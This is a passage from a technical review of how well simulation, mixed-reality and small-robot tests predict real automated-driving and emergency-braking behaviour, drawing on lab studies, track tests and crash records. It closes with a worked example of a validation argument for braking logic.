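| Modular, easier | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, harder | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |
| End-to-end, easier | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, harder | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

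Mixed reality matched the real failure count in all six rows, but three of those rows are no help in comparing the modes because every run passed. In the other three, the simulation missed the modular system's failures, produced spurious failures for the end-to-end system, and missed the end-to-end system's real failures in the unfamiliar room. A tester therefore cannot correct such a simulator by assuming that it is always too strict or always too lenient.

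### How much eight runs can show

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if two modes have the same failure rate. The modular system failed in four of eight real runs and none of eight simulated ones, which gives a two-sided probability of about 0.08, suggestive but above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence is much stronger for the end-to-end system in the harder scenario, where the probability is about 0.008. In the unfamiliar room the probability is 0.10, the lowest possible with only three runs in each mode.

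The matching results for mixed reality are also less certain than they look. With four failures in eight runs, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 16 to 84% in each mode, so the true rates could differ widely. The two failures in the ViL test are compatible with both the real and simulated results. The team would have needed nearly 60 runs in each mode to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 50% and 25%.

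The stopping rule slightly lowered the modular system's measured failure rate in the real tests. The team ran each real test at least five times and continued until the car had succeeded at least four times, so the modular system's eighth and final run had to be a success. Leaving that run out gives four failures in seven runs, or 57%, which is a fairer estimate of the failure rate under this rule.

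Lambertenghi and colleagues write that the modular system's mixed-reality failures had the same type and location as the real ones. The types do match, with two collisions and two lane departures in each mode, but the locations appear to match less well. The car completed an average of 62% of the track in the real runs and 75% in mixed reality. Four runs in each mode completed the whole track, so the failed runs must have ended, on average, after about 24% of it in reality and 50% in mixed reality. The team does note that the lane departures occurred at slightly different places.

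The team compared paths using the Fréchet distance, the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one path and a dog along the other without either turning back. In the harder scenario, the end-to-end system's simulated paths differed from the real ones by 3.25 m and its mixed-reality paths by only 0.30 m. But if one car crashes halfway round and the other finishes, the Fréchet distance is at least the distance from the crash site to the finish. A large value may therefore simply mean that one run failed, even if the paths matched until then. All runs finished in the easier scenario, so its results don't have this problem. There, mixed reality reduced the distance from 0.53 to 0.27 m for the end-to-end system and from 0.31 to 0.19 m for the modular one.

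### Perception or motion

Comparing the modes helps find the cause of a disagreement, because going from SiL to ViL makes the car's motion real, and going on to mixed reality makes most of the sensor data real too.

For the end-to-end system in the harder scenario, real motion made no difference, but real images removed all five failures. This is good evidence that perception caused the failures. The network had learned from real images, and the simulated ones looked different. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical to the real images, the simulated images scored 0.21 and the mixed-reality images scored 0.93. The mixed-reality score is high partly because most of each image is real, so it is a poor measure of how realistic the virtual obstacle looked.

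To find the cause of the modular system's failures, the team bypassed perception and gave the planner the exact obstacle positions. The car then passed all eight real and all eight simulated runs. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that perception caused the failures and that the simulation hid them by supplying ideal sensor data.

That is probably right, but motion may have contributed. The two ViL failures occurred with simulated sensor data, so if they were not due to chance, the real car's motion or timing must have played a part. The simulated car also turned more tightly than the real one, with an average left turning radius of about 0.98 m compared with 1.79 m. A car that turns more tightly can still avoid an obstacle it detects late, so the simulation may have passed partly for that reason. The bypass test cannot rule this out, because it gives the planner exact positions even for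 obstacles that the depth sensor has not yet detected.

The team measured motion separately by sending the same recorded commands to the real and simulated cars. In the ViL tests, the turning radius matched the real one to within a centimetre. This match was almost guaranteed because the same physical car carried out the same commands. It shows that the car repeats its turns well, but not that the test could predict how a different car turns.

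### Why the ranking may reverse for braking

ViL testing reproduced the car's braking distance less accurately than pure simulation did. The real car stopped in 18 cm on average. The simulated distance was 2 cm too short (about 11%), and the ViL distance was 5 cm too long (about 28%). On this evidence alone, a laboratory testing automatic emergency braking (AEB) might prefer the simulation.

The simulated car's stopping distance was close to the real car's only because two errors nearly cancelled. The simulated car approached a third more slowly, braking from an average of 0.29 m/s compared with 0.43 m/s for the real car. It also braked about half as hard, with a deceleration of roughly 0.26 m/s² compared with 0.5 m/s², calculated using a = v²/(2d). From 0.43 m/s, the simulated car would have needed about 35 cm to stop. These figures are rough because the published values are averages over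 three throttle settings.

The 5 cm error needs a different explanation, because the ViL test used the real car's brakes. Each mode triggered the brakes from its own estimate of the car's position. The car averaged 0.42 m/s in the ViL test, so position data that arrived 0.12 seconds late could explain the whole error. The team timed individual parts of the system but did not report the total delay from the car's movement to the brake command. If delay is the cause, the test would record false failures for obstacles between 18 and 23 cm beyond the point where braking should begin. Mixed-reality tests track the car's position in the same way and would probably have the same error, but the team did not measure braking in that mode.

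Some of the motion data cannot be correct as published. In the three-second throttle test, the simulated car travelled 30% farther than the real one, yet its listed average speed was 70% lower. The listed decelerations are all below 0.01 m/s², far too low to stop a car within 18 cm. A laboratory choosing a test mode for braking should therefore repeat the brake test from equal speeds and measure the delay.

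The driving tests provide no evidence about emergency braking either. All the obstacles were stationary, the speeds were below 1 m/s, and neither system had to stop for an obstacle. A late position update matters much more when a second robot crosses the lane than when the obstacles are stationary.

### The earlier "Mind the Gap" study

The 2025 study builds on an older comparison that did not include ViL or mixed-reality tests. In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella compared a 1:16-scale Donkeycar with its digital twin on a track 11 m long and 52 cm wide. Three neural networks steered the car at up to 1.4 m/s, with no obstacles on the track.

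All the networks drove 50 laps under normal conditions without leaving the track. The team then disturbed the camera images, either by adding one of 19 effects, such as blur or fog, at five strengths, or by adding a pattern calculated to mislead the network (an adversarial attack). In total, the cars drove 642 laps, in 321 pairs of one simulated and one real lap.

Stocco and colleagues scored each lap from 0, for no failure, to 15, for leaving the track for good in the first section. The simulated and real laps scored the same in 185 pairs (58%). With effects such as blur, the real lap was worse in 76 pairs and the simulated lap in 44. With adversarial attacks, the simulated lap was worse in 16 of 36 pairs and the real lap was never worse. One network failed 8 of 12 simulated laps under attack but passed all 12 real ones, so a tester relying on the simulation would have reported eight false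 failures.

The 58% figure understates how often the verdicts agreed, because two failures at different places on the track count as a mismatch. The published counts for the blur-type effects can be converted approximately to pass and fail. The table compares the converted counts with the later results of Sohail and colleagues, who added patches of noise to the camera images of a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot.

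| Outcome | Stocco and colleagues | Sohail and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | about 180 | 58 |
| Both pass | 61 | 31 |
| Missed failure | 25 | 28 |
| Spurious failure | about 18 | 3 |

The verdicts agreed in about 85% of pairs in the older study and 74% in the newer one. Most of that agreement came from disturbances that caused a failure in both simulation and reality. Simulated passes were less reliable, as 29% of them failed in reality in the older study and 47% in the newer one. The robot arms in *SO-101 Bench* showed the same tendency, with 57 failures missed in simulation and 10 spurious ones.

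Neither car comparison used fully matched runs. Stocco and colleagues trained one version of each network on simulated laps and another on real laps, so some disagreements between the simulated and real results may come from the training. The 2025 study used the same trained network in every mode. This put the simulation at a disadvantage because its images differed from those the network was trained on, but using the same network is the right choice for testing a finished product.

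Sohail and colleagues deliberately used an oval track in simulation and a U-shaped track with tighter turns for the real runs. Some of their 28 missed failures may therefore come from the harder track. They also compared each of their 60 real runs with two simulated runs, so the 120 comparisons are not independent. Half of the 60 disturbances had caused a failure in simulation and half had not. A different mix would have changed the overall agreement rate, even with the same robot and simulator.

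The older study also shows why a tester should measure the car's path as well as its commands. The distributions of steering commands in simulation and reality were statistically indistinguishable, but the distributions of the car's position in the lane differed. If Stocco and colleagues had compared only the commands, they would have concluded that the simulation was accurate. They had to estimate the real car's position from its camera images, with an average error of 2.3 cm. The wall cameras in the 2025 study removed most of that uncertainty.

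Simulation can still help a laboratory decide which runs to repeat with the real robot. Stocco and colleagues measured how uncertain each network was during the 86 laps it passed in simulation. Repeating only the laps with higher uncertainty would have taken 42 real laps instead of 86 and found 21 of the 25 failures that simulation had missed. The four it would have overlooked were all severe, with the car leaving the track and not returning.

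### What agreement on one robot establishes

The 2025 study is reasonable evidence that mixed-reality tests can reveal perception failures when that small car steers around stationary obstacles at low speed. The evidence that they reveal nearly all such failures is weaker, because the real car failed only seven times in the six comparisons. By the same calculation as for rare failures, a laboratory would need 59 real failures, all of them repeated in the matched mixed-reality test, to show with 95% confidence that the test misses fewer than 5% of real failures. Real passes do not count towards the 59, so the laboratory has to include scenarios that the robot often fails.

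The results also apply only to the validated range, meaning the speeds, objects and conditions in which the laboratory compared the modes. In the unfamiliar room, the end-to-end system went from passing every real run to failing every one. A retrained network or a new camera may have a similar effect, so the laboratory should then repeat at least the comparisons that the change could affect.

These results are not yet evidence about cars, because the real runs in each driving comparison used a small robot. Lambertenghi and colleagues state that they did not assess whether their findings transfer to full-size vehicles. If engineers adjust the simulator until its car also needs a radius of 1.79 m to turn left, they will have a better model of that particular Donkeycar, including whatever peculiarity in its steering makes it turn more widely to the left than to the right.

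## Comparing laboratory results with full-size cars and road records

Even if a robot and its simulation agree perfectly, a car may behave differently. Checking this takes two further comparisons. Testers first compare the laboratory results with those from a full-size car on a test track, where they choose the obstacle, speed and weather. Analysts then compare the track results with crash records and complaints from ordinary traffic, where testers don't control these conditions.

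### A real car in front of virtual obstacles

*Dynamic Vehicle-in-the-Loop* (Drechsler, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) tested automatic emergency braking (AEB) with an electric Smart Fortwo on an empty track, while the simulator CARLA supplied the other road users. A computer outside the car ran both the simulation and the AEB function. It sent pedal and steering commands to the car over Wi-Fi and received the car's position 100 times a second. Small motors pressed the car's original pedals.

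The team used four Euro NCAP scenarios, each at 20, 30, 40 and 50 km/h. The obstacle was a stationary car, a pedestrian or cyclist moving ahead in the lane, or a child running out from behind parked cars. It also ran the same tests with a mathematical model in place of the real car.

The model began to slow down 16 milliseconds after the function triggered, on average, and the real car after 225 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.9 m in the extra 209 milliseconds. A message took only 5 milliseconds to travel to the car and back, so moving the computer into the car would barely have shortened the delay. Most of the delay came from the pedal motors, the car itself and the position measurement. A production AEB function doesn't need a motor to press the pedal, so the 225 milliseconds applies only to this test car.

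The team also repeated the 40 km/h approach to the stationary car 12 times. The standard deviation of the stopping position was 1 cm in simulation and 16 cm with the real car. If a simulation correctly predicts that the car will stop 20 cm short of the obstacle on average, a real car with that spread would still hit it in about one run in ten.

The stopping position would probably vary more in a true emergency stop, because these stops started early. The function subtracts a safety offset of 6 m from the distance, then starts its gentlest braking, at 3 m/s², when the time to collision (TTC) falls below v/3 + 0.5 seconds. At 40 km/h that threshold is 4.2 seconds, and the centres of the two cars are still 53 m apart when the car reaches it. Braking at 3 m/s² takes only 21 m, so the controller has time to correct small errors. With full braking at the last moment, the controller would not have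 that time, and the standard deviation of the real car's delay, 27 milliseconds, would shift the stopping position by 30 cm.

The real car also exposed faults that the simulation missed. During the repeated stops, it braked harder than the function commanded. The time to collision rose above the threshold, the function released the brake, and the car briefly accelerated towards the obstacle before the function braked again. This never happened in the simulation because brake force there was proportional to pedal position. In the child scenario, the real car drifted slightly sideways. The function then treated a parked car as an obstacle in its lane and braked too early, mostly at 40 and 50 km/h.

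Nothing in the braking logic prevents an early release of the brake, but it is unknown how often this would happen in a production car. The pedal motors made this car's braking hard to control precisely, and a car with better brake control might never slow enough to trigger this.

The real car was more repeatable than the simulated car in one respect. Its position along the track varied by 0.35 m between runs, averaged over the whole drive, compared with 0.60 m for the simulated car. The simulator and the driving function ran without a common clock, so late position updates made the simulated car speed up at odd moments. A laboratory therefore can't assume that repeated simulation runs will be identical.

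Drechsler and colleagues found that the difference in motion between the real and simulated cars grew with speed in every scenario. Part of the difference arose because the real car didn't reach the intended 40 km/h and so approached the obstacle more slowly. The team compared speeds, positions and braking stages but not pass/fail verdicts, and it used no physical obstacles. The tests therefore show what the vehicle model left out, but not whether the car would brake the same way for a soft target on a track. The team planned to make that comparison next.

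### Simulated failures repeated on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared verdicts from simulation with physical tests. They wrote the scenarios in a formal language so that a computer could vary details such as when a pedestrian starts to cross and whether the pedestrian hesitates. They searched the simulated results for safe, unsafe and borderline cases, then repeated a small selection with a full-size automated car and a pedestrian dummy at a Californian test site. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite the study as an example of repeating simulated scenarios with a real vehicle.

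Of the track runs based on unsafe simulations, 62.5% were also unsafe, while 93.3% of those based on safe simulations were also safe. The simulation therefore produced more false alarms than missed failures.

The second percentage matters more to anyone relying on a simulated pass. The smallest run counts that would give these percentages are 5 of 8 and 14 of 15. If one of 15 simulated passes failed on the track, the 95% confidence interval for that failure rate would extend to 32%. The team chose its cases deliberately, so neither percentage applies to traffic in general.

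Simulated passes were less reliable in the two small-robot comparisons than in the track study, but the small-robot teams had deliberately disturbed the camera images, so this doesn't mean that simulation works better for cars. The track study does support using simulation to choose which tests to repeat when track time is scarce. But a tester who repeated only the simulated failures would never find the failures that occur only on the track, so the selection has to include some simulated passes, preferably narrow ones.

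### Stunt turns in a simulator and a real Mini

A November 2026 study shows that individual measurements can differ in how well they transfer. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi tested a controller that performs J-turns, in which the car drives backwards, spins through 180 degrees and continues forwards in the same direction of travel. The manoeuvre is relevant to emergency braking because both take the tyres to the limit of their grip, where vehicle models are least accurate.

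The team ran 1,152 trials in CARLA. A trial passed if the car turned 180 degrees, give or take 10, and had stopped spinning and sliding when the controller handed back control. Only 195 trials (16.9%) passed, although the controller's developers had reported a 90% success rate under the conditions used to develop it.

The drop doesn't estimate how often the controller would fail on a road, because the team deliberately varied the speed and angle at which the controller switches between phases, and six of the 12 combinations never worked. In a quarter of the trials, the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road. None of these passed, most likely because the car was still settling on its suspension. These failures may be spurious, since real cars aren't dropped onto the road before a manoeuvre. Without these trials, the pass rate is 22.6%.

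The team then carried out two J-turns with a real Mini Cooper in an empty car park, at about 6 m/s.

| Measurement | Simulation, average of passed trials | First real run | Second real run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of heading | 181.6° | 179.3° | 170.7° |
| Peak yaw rate (turning rate) | 150°/s | 40°/s | 128°/s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 17.0 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² | 4.9 m/s² |
| Peak roll angle | 0.25° | 2.63° | 1.94° |

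The change of heading in simulation closely matched that of the real car. Chandra Shekar and colleagues also report close agreement in sideslip, the angle between where a car points and where it travels, with peaks of about 88 degrees in reality and 85 in simulation. But they calculated the real car's sideslip from its heading instead of measuring it directly, and they assumed that the car kept travelling in its original direction. Under that assumption, any car that turns through 180 degrees passes through a sideslip of 90, so the agreement in sideslip adds almost no evidence beyond the heading result.

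The team's published numbers don't support its conclusion that yaw rate carries over once it is adjusted for speed. Under the development conditions, the simulated car reached 208 degrees per second and 12.8 m/s, or about 16 degrees per metre. The two real runs reached at most 5.6 m/s, with about 7 degrees per metre in one and 23 in the other. In the graph that compares the curves, the team had compressed the real runs in time and rescaled their yaw rate, so the similar shapes aren't independent evidence either.

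The simulated forces and roll clearly did not match the real car's. The simulation produced a sideways acceleration of 17 m/s², which is nearly twice the limit set by its friction coefficient of 0.9 and more than ordinary tyres can produce on dry asphalt. The real car had much less sideways acceleration, yet it rolled about ten times as far. The speed difference can't explain this, because a faster turn should produce more roll. The team suspects that the simulated suspension is too stiff and shifts weight between the wheels incorrectly.

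Stopping distance also depends on tyre force and weight shift, so the errors in the simulated car's sideways motion are a reason to check its braking model, though they don't prove that model wrong. Anyone using the same simulated car to predict an emergency stop should first compare its deceleration and nose dip with a real car's.

The team made both real runs where the simulation predicted that the manoeuvre could succeed. This is sensible with a car that might roll over, but the team therefore never tested a predicted failure. Two successes in two runs are compatible with any true success rate from 16% to 100%.

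The simulated trials show that a loose pass criterion can hide a controller's failure. The simulator's built-in score accepted any final heading within 25 degrees of the target, even if the car reached it by rotating after the controller had handed back control. The highest score, 54.2%, came from a combination of settings in which no trial passed the stricter test. The controller had ended the turn too early, and the car had then coasted round. A braking test has the same weakness if it records only the final gap to the obstacle, because a safety driver or the robot's own protective stop may have completed the braking.

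### How thin the evidence on small robots is

None of these comparisons involved a small robot. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies and found 76 that used full-size vehicles and nine that used small vehicles or robots. No study used both. Only one examined whether a small vehicle is a valid substitute for a full-size one.

The mapping lists 34 studies that report safety outcomes such as collisions, near misses or the number of failed runs. Two of the nine small-vehicle studies are on that list, including the older Donkeycar comparison. The true number is probably a little higher, since the newer Donkeycar study in four test modes also counted failures but isn't listed. The evidence on braking is even thinner. Six of the 235 studies tested an AEB function. Four compared braking or deceleration, all with full-size cars.

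These counts cover only peer-reviewed work in English since 2018 that mentions the reality gap or a related term. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that the counts may miss unpublished industrial practice. A carmaker may well have compared a robot with a car without publishing the results. Another review, *Reduced Scale Mobile Robots for Autonomous Driving Research* (2025), covers 134 studies of small platforms and still lists the transfer of algorithms to real vehicles as future work.

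*On the Suitability of Small-Sized Vehicles for Autonomous-Driving Research* by Petrović and Muhammad (2025) is the only suitability study. According to the mapping, it reports how accurately the vehicle detects objects, how many images it processes per second and how people rate it. The mapping does not include it among the studies with collision rates, braking measurements or matched comparisons between simulation and reality.

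A thesis that Muhammad supervised helps clarify what "suitable" means here. Petrović (2023), in *Donkey Car platform for autonomous driving research*, scored a Donkeycar in categories such as self-driving, sensor integration, cost, documentation and ease of use. The experiments included driving indoors and mapping a corridor with lidar. Petrović concludes that the platform is acceptable for small-scale research, a much narrower claim than saying it can replace a full-size car.

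The thesis also says that small vehicles can "match commercial vehicles in almost all areas". Its supporting examples are lane following, object detection, mapping and parking on small platforms, all with results their developers considered acceptable. None of them tests whether a small vehicle stops or fails to stop in the same situations as a car.

*Towards Validation of Autonomous Vehicles Across Scales using an Integrated Digital Twin Framework* (Samak, Samak and Krovi, 2024) presents software models of four vehicles at three scales, all running a common navigation program. This could make it easier to use the same code on a robot and a car. However, Lambertenghi and colleagues place the paper among the 16 studies with no substantive evaluation and the 23 with no reported metric. It therefore provides a tool for comparing scales but does not measure how well results transfer.

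The missing experiment could be small. A laboratory could run the same AEB function on a robot and a car and find the shortest obstacle distance at which each still stops. Suppose the converted robot result predicts 16.2 m and the car needs 17.5 m. Measuring this 1.3 m error is more useful than checking whether the robot and car tests give the same outcome, because with obstacles at 10 and 30 m the outcomes would match despite the error. Repeating the comparison at several speeds would show whether the error stays constant or grows, as it did between the model and the Smart.

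### From the test track to crash records

A car that stops for a soft target on a dry track may still crash in traffic, so measuring how much AEB reduces real crashes requires road data. In *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (2017), Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without AEB. Cars with both a collision warning and AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 50% less often per insured year, while cars with only a warning did so 27% less often.

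In 2025, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers pool their data with NHTSA, published a much larger analysis, using data on about 98 million vehicles. AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023.

These results are strong evidence that AEB works in traffic, but they also show that crash rates cannot be inferred directly from test results. Cars that reliably stop for a stationary target in tests still have about half as many front-to-rear crashes as cars without AEB. Some of the remaining crashes happen on wet roads, at higher speeds or at angles that the tests leave out. In others, AEB may have braked and made the impact milder, but the collision still counts as a crash.

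The difference is greater for pedestrians. In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022), Cicchino found that AEB with pedestrian detection reduced pedestrian crashes by about a quarter. The study found no evidence of a benefit on dark roads without street lighting, at speed limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, or when the car was turning. The partnership's analysis found a reduction of only 9% in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. The two studies covered different vehicles and kinds of crash, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but both are well below the effect on front-to-rear crashes.

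A daylight test with a dummy crossing in front of a car that drives straight ahead would have revealed none of those three exceptions. IIHS added a night-time pedestrian test after the finding, and the 2024 US standard also requires tests in darkness. Laboratory testers can use crash data to decide which scenarios to add, but only after people have been hurt.

### Why crash data are hard to interpret

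Cars with and without AEB may differ in other ways that affect crash rates, because drivers aren't assigned AEB at random. When the function was an optional extra, the people who paid for it may have been more careful than other buyers. It often came in a package with better headlights or other assistance, which may have prevented some of the crashes. Cars with AEB also tend to be newer, and newer cars tend to have newer tyres. Researchers can compare cars of the same model and adjust for the driver's age, but they can't adjust for something the records don't contain, such as how closely a driver usually follows other cars.

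The annual distance each car covers is also often unknown. Some researchers therefore compare two types of crash within the same group of cars. They count how often the cars hit the vehicle ahead, which AEB should affect, and how often another vehicle hits them from behind, which it supposedly shouldn't. If cars with AEB drive farther, both counts rise and their ratio stays the same.

Cicchino's 2017 results cast doubt on that assumption, because cars with a warning and AEB were struck from behind 20% more often. If AEB actually reduces front-to-rear collisions by 40% but increases the comparison crashes by 20%, the ratio falls to 0.6/1.2, or one half, and the researchers report a 50% reduction. The extra rear impacts could come from cars braking hard to avoid a collision or braking for no reason, since both give the driver behind less time to react. Police reports rarely distinguish between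 the two.

Police records also omit unreported crashes. If AEB slows a car from 40 to 10 km/h before impact, the collision may leave only a scratched bumper and go unreported, so it looks like a crash avoided. This hardly affects estimates of injuries, but it makes AEB look better than it is at stopping the car in time.

For the same reasons, it is hard to tell whether a better test score leads to fewer crashes. Cars with high scores tend to be newer and better equipped in other ways. The improvement from 46 to 52% came as tests were becoming more demanding, but sensors and software were also improving, so it is unclear how much the tests contributed. A more convincing study would compare cars of similar age and price whose scores differ in one scenario, and count only crashes of that type. Even then, a score based on full stops might not predict injuries, because slowing from 60 to 20 km/h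 fails the test but may save a pedestrian's life.

### Unwanted braking and other surprises on the road

Most unwanted braking doesn't end in a crash, so complaints to regulators are a better source than crash databases. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Honda Accord and CR-V cars after drivers reported that the cars had braked with nothing in the way. In April 2024, it extended the investigation to nearly 3 million vehicles.

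The size of that fleet explains why laboratories miss these faults. If each car covers 15,000 km a year, the fleet drives 45 billion km. Even 1,000 unwanted braking events in a year would be one per 45 million km. Showing that a function has a lower rate of unwanted braking would take about 135 million km without an event. The true rate is probably higher than the number of complaints implies, because most drivers don't report an event that did no harm. Some complaints may also describe correct braking for something the driver hadn't noticed. Complaints can therefore show that a problem exists, but they are a weak basis for calculating how often it occurs.

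Some such faults appear without millions of kilometres of driving. In October 2021, Tesla recalled more than 11,000 cars within days of sending them a software update. A communication fault between two chips in the driving computer had disturbed the processing of camera images, so the software calculated wrong speeds for other vehicles, and some cars gave false warnings or braked. A robot with a different computer could not have found this fault, but a hardware-in-the-loop (HiL) bench with the production computer could in principle have done so if testers had put the computer through the same start-up and sleep cycles as customers' cars.

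Traffic also contains objects and people that test targets don't represent. IIHS tests published in 2025 found that clothing with reflective strips, which makes people easier for drivers to see at night, could prevent some cars' AEB from recognising a pedestrian. A laboratory can easily put such clothing on a dummy, but somebody has to think of testing it first. Road records and the experience of road workers can suggest such cases.

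Other problems develop as a car ages. Dirt may cover a radar, a repair shop may refit a camera at a slightly different angle, and tyres wear down. A tester can simulate each of these changes separately, but only inspections of used cars can show how common they are and which ones occur together.

Drivers also adapt to the function. Someone who trusts it may look at the road less often, and someone who has had several false alarms may switch it off. Either response can cancel part of the benefit measured on a track, where a driving robot or trained driver behaves the same way in every run. Before using a crash study to check a laboratory result, a tester therefore needs to know whether the cars in the study had AEB switched on or only installed. If one driver in ten has switched it off, a function that prevents 55% of crashes when active will appear to prevent about 50%.

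## Arguing that the results transfer to the road

Crash records become useful only after a function has been on sale for years. Before that, a laboratory has its robot runs and perhaps a few track tests. To conclude anything about a car from them, it needs an argument that someone else can check. Such a transfer argument has five premises:

1. The software on the robot was the version, with the settings, that will run in the car.
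2. The testers listed and measured every difference between the rig and the car that could affect the result.
3. They showed that each difference is harmless for this claim, or put a limit on its effect.
4. The intended use lies within the validated range.
5. The robot passed by more than the remaining uncertainty.

If all five premises are true, a pass on the robot is good evidence that the car would pass too, but if any is false, the result may apply only to the robot. The argument can be weak even when each premise is likely to be true. If each has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true is only 59%.

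### What would defeat each premise

The premise that the robot and the car run the same software is the easiest to check. A checksum, a short number calculated from a file, almost certainly changes when the file does, so the laboratory can record checksums for the program and its settings and compare them with the car's. The premise fails if someone adjusted a threshold to suit the robot, or if the code that connects the robot's sensors smooths the data before the braking logic receives them. It also fails when the carmaker updates the software after the test. The laboratory then has to show that the update cannot affect the result, or repeat the runs.

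Testers can compare the car's values with the rig's for all six parts of the test loop, but they can't prove that their list of differences is complete, because they will miss any they haven't thought of. In the tests by Drechsler and colleagues, the Smart braked too early for a parked car because it had drifted slightly sideways, which few people would have listed beforehand. A better check is to predict a result before running the test. If the testers expect a braking request at 19 m in a new scenario and it comes at 16 m, something is missing from the list.

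Whether a difference is harmless depends on the claim. Hobby tyres do no harm if the claim extends only to the braking request, but they matter a great deal if it includes the stop. The premise that each difference is harmless or limited usually fails because two differences interact. The Smart braked harder than its function commanded. This alone would only have shortened the stop, but combined with a fixed time-to-collision (TTC) threshold, it made the function release the brake too early. Testers should therefore vary the largest differences together as well as one at a time.

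Most arguments from small robots are weakest on the validated range, meaning the conditions in which comparisons with a real car have shown agreement. A laboratory that has made no such comparisons has no validated range for claims about cars. A run is invalid if even one log entry falls outside the range. The range can also have gaps. If a function switches to a different rule at 30 km/h, agreement between robot and car at 20 and 50 km/h does not guarantee agreement at 35 km/h.

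The premise about the margin fails if the testers left out a source of error or treated related errors as independent.

### Tolerance bands and safety margins

In *Argumentation in ADAS Simulation Validity using Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation*, Reisgys, Elgharbawy and colleagues (2021) separate uncertainty into random variation, which further study cannot remove, and errors due to lack of knowledge, which better models can reduce. They consider a simulation valid if its error lies within a tolerance band set by the random variation of proving-ground tests. They applied this rule to a software-in-the-loop (SiL) simulation of a truck's emergency braking in three scenarios.

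A tolerance band helps a tester decide whether to trust the simulator, but it does not add a margin to the simulator's results. The Smart's stopping position, for example, had a standard deviation of 16 cm. If the band extends two standard deviations on each side, a simulated car that always stops 30 cm too early is valid. When that simulated car stops 20 cm before an obstacle, the real car will on average hit the obstacle, so the tester still has to subtract the 30 cm from the simulated clearance. Careless track work also makes it easier for the simulator to pass, because more variation in the real runs widens the band.

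A 2023 follow-up by Reisgys, Plaum and colleagues, *Validation and Plausibilization of X-in-the-Loop Tests for Driving Automation*, compared individual runs using production software from Daimler Truck. A truck drove at highway speed towards a stationary car, five times on the track and once in simulation. For a simulated run to match a track run, five outcomes had to be the same: whether the truck avoided a collision, whether the time to collision stayed above a limit, and whether the system warned, braked partially and braked fully. The truck's position, speed and heading also had to be similar, within limits based on how much the track runs differed from one another.

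The simulation and the track test gave the same pass-or-fail result in all five pairs, but their motion matched in only three. The team then added an error to the simulated sensor's reading of the distance to the car ahead, which made the simulated truck brake earlier. The results still agreed in all five pairs, but the motion matched in none. A laboratory that compared only passes and failures would have accepted a simulator with a faulty sensor.

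In another scenario, the truck turned right across a pedestrian's path. The system braked in the simulation and in two of three track runs. In the third, it did not, and the driver had to brake. This may be a failure that the simulation missed, and the team might not have found it with a single track run.

A laboratory can make its simulator look better by driving fewer track runs, because the team's method then sets a higher limit. Five runs give ten pairs to compare, and three runs give only three. For normally distributed differences, the limit lies 2.9 standard deviations above the average with ten values and 7.7 with three. Reisgys and colleagues call a single comparison "plausibilization", a preliminary step, and require repeated runs in both settings for validation. Anyone who copies the method should also fix the largest acceptable difference in advance, based on how much error the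 claim allows.

*Statistical Validation Framework for Automotive Vehicle Simulations Using Uncertainty Learning* comes closer to adding a margin. It predicts the simulator's error in conditions where no real tests were run and includes that error in the final decision. If the total is too large for a clear decision, engineers working with either vehicle simulations or laboratory robots can measure uncertain values more precisely, control the test setup better, or improve the model and validate it in more conditions.

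### Worked example: a stationary car at up to 50 km/h

Suppose a laboratory wants to claim that a braking logic avoids a stationary car at up to 50 km/h. It uses a 1:10 scale robot whose manoeuvres take as long as the car's, so the robot drives at 1.39 m/s to represent 50 km/h. The robot runs the product's code with its original settings, and a separate program multiplies the measured distances and speeds by ten. The logic has a single stage, which requests full braking when the time to collision (TTC) falls to 1.4 seconds. At 50 km/h, that should happen 19.4 m before the obstacle.

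The word "avoids" must be removed from the claim first, because the robot's brakes and tyres differ from the car's and the runs can show only when the logic requests braking. Whether the car then stops depends on values that must come from the car.

The phrase "a stationary car" is also too broad. The robot detected a cardboard box with its own sensor, so the test provides no evidence that the car's camera or radar would detect another car. The claim can cover only what happens once the obstacle is on the object list.

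A claim about speeds "up to 50 km/h" includes walking pace, at which a small robot may hardly move. The 1:10 model by Kumari and colleagues needed about 0.17 m/s to start moving, which corresponds to 6 km/h at full scale. The laboratory tested the equivalent of 20 to 50 km/h, so the claim should be limited to that range.

The laboratory then does 59 varied runs at the equivalent of 50 km/h, where this logic has the least distance to spare. The latest braking request comes 1.90 m before the box, or 19.0 m at full scale. With 59 independent runs, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of further runs under the same conditions would request braking no later than that. It can then subtract the stopping distance and every remaining uncertainty:

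| | Distance at full scale |
|---|---|
| Latest braking request | 19.0 m |
| Stopping distance with a 0.3 s delay and 8 m/s² | −16.2 m |
| Position error of 2 cm on the floor | −0.2 m |
| Rig delay known only to within 20 ms | −0.3 m |
| Car's brake delay might be 0.4 s | −1.4 m |
| Car's deceleration might be 7.5 m/s² | −0.8 m |
| Distance left | 0.1 m |

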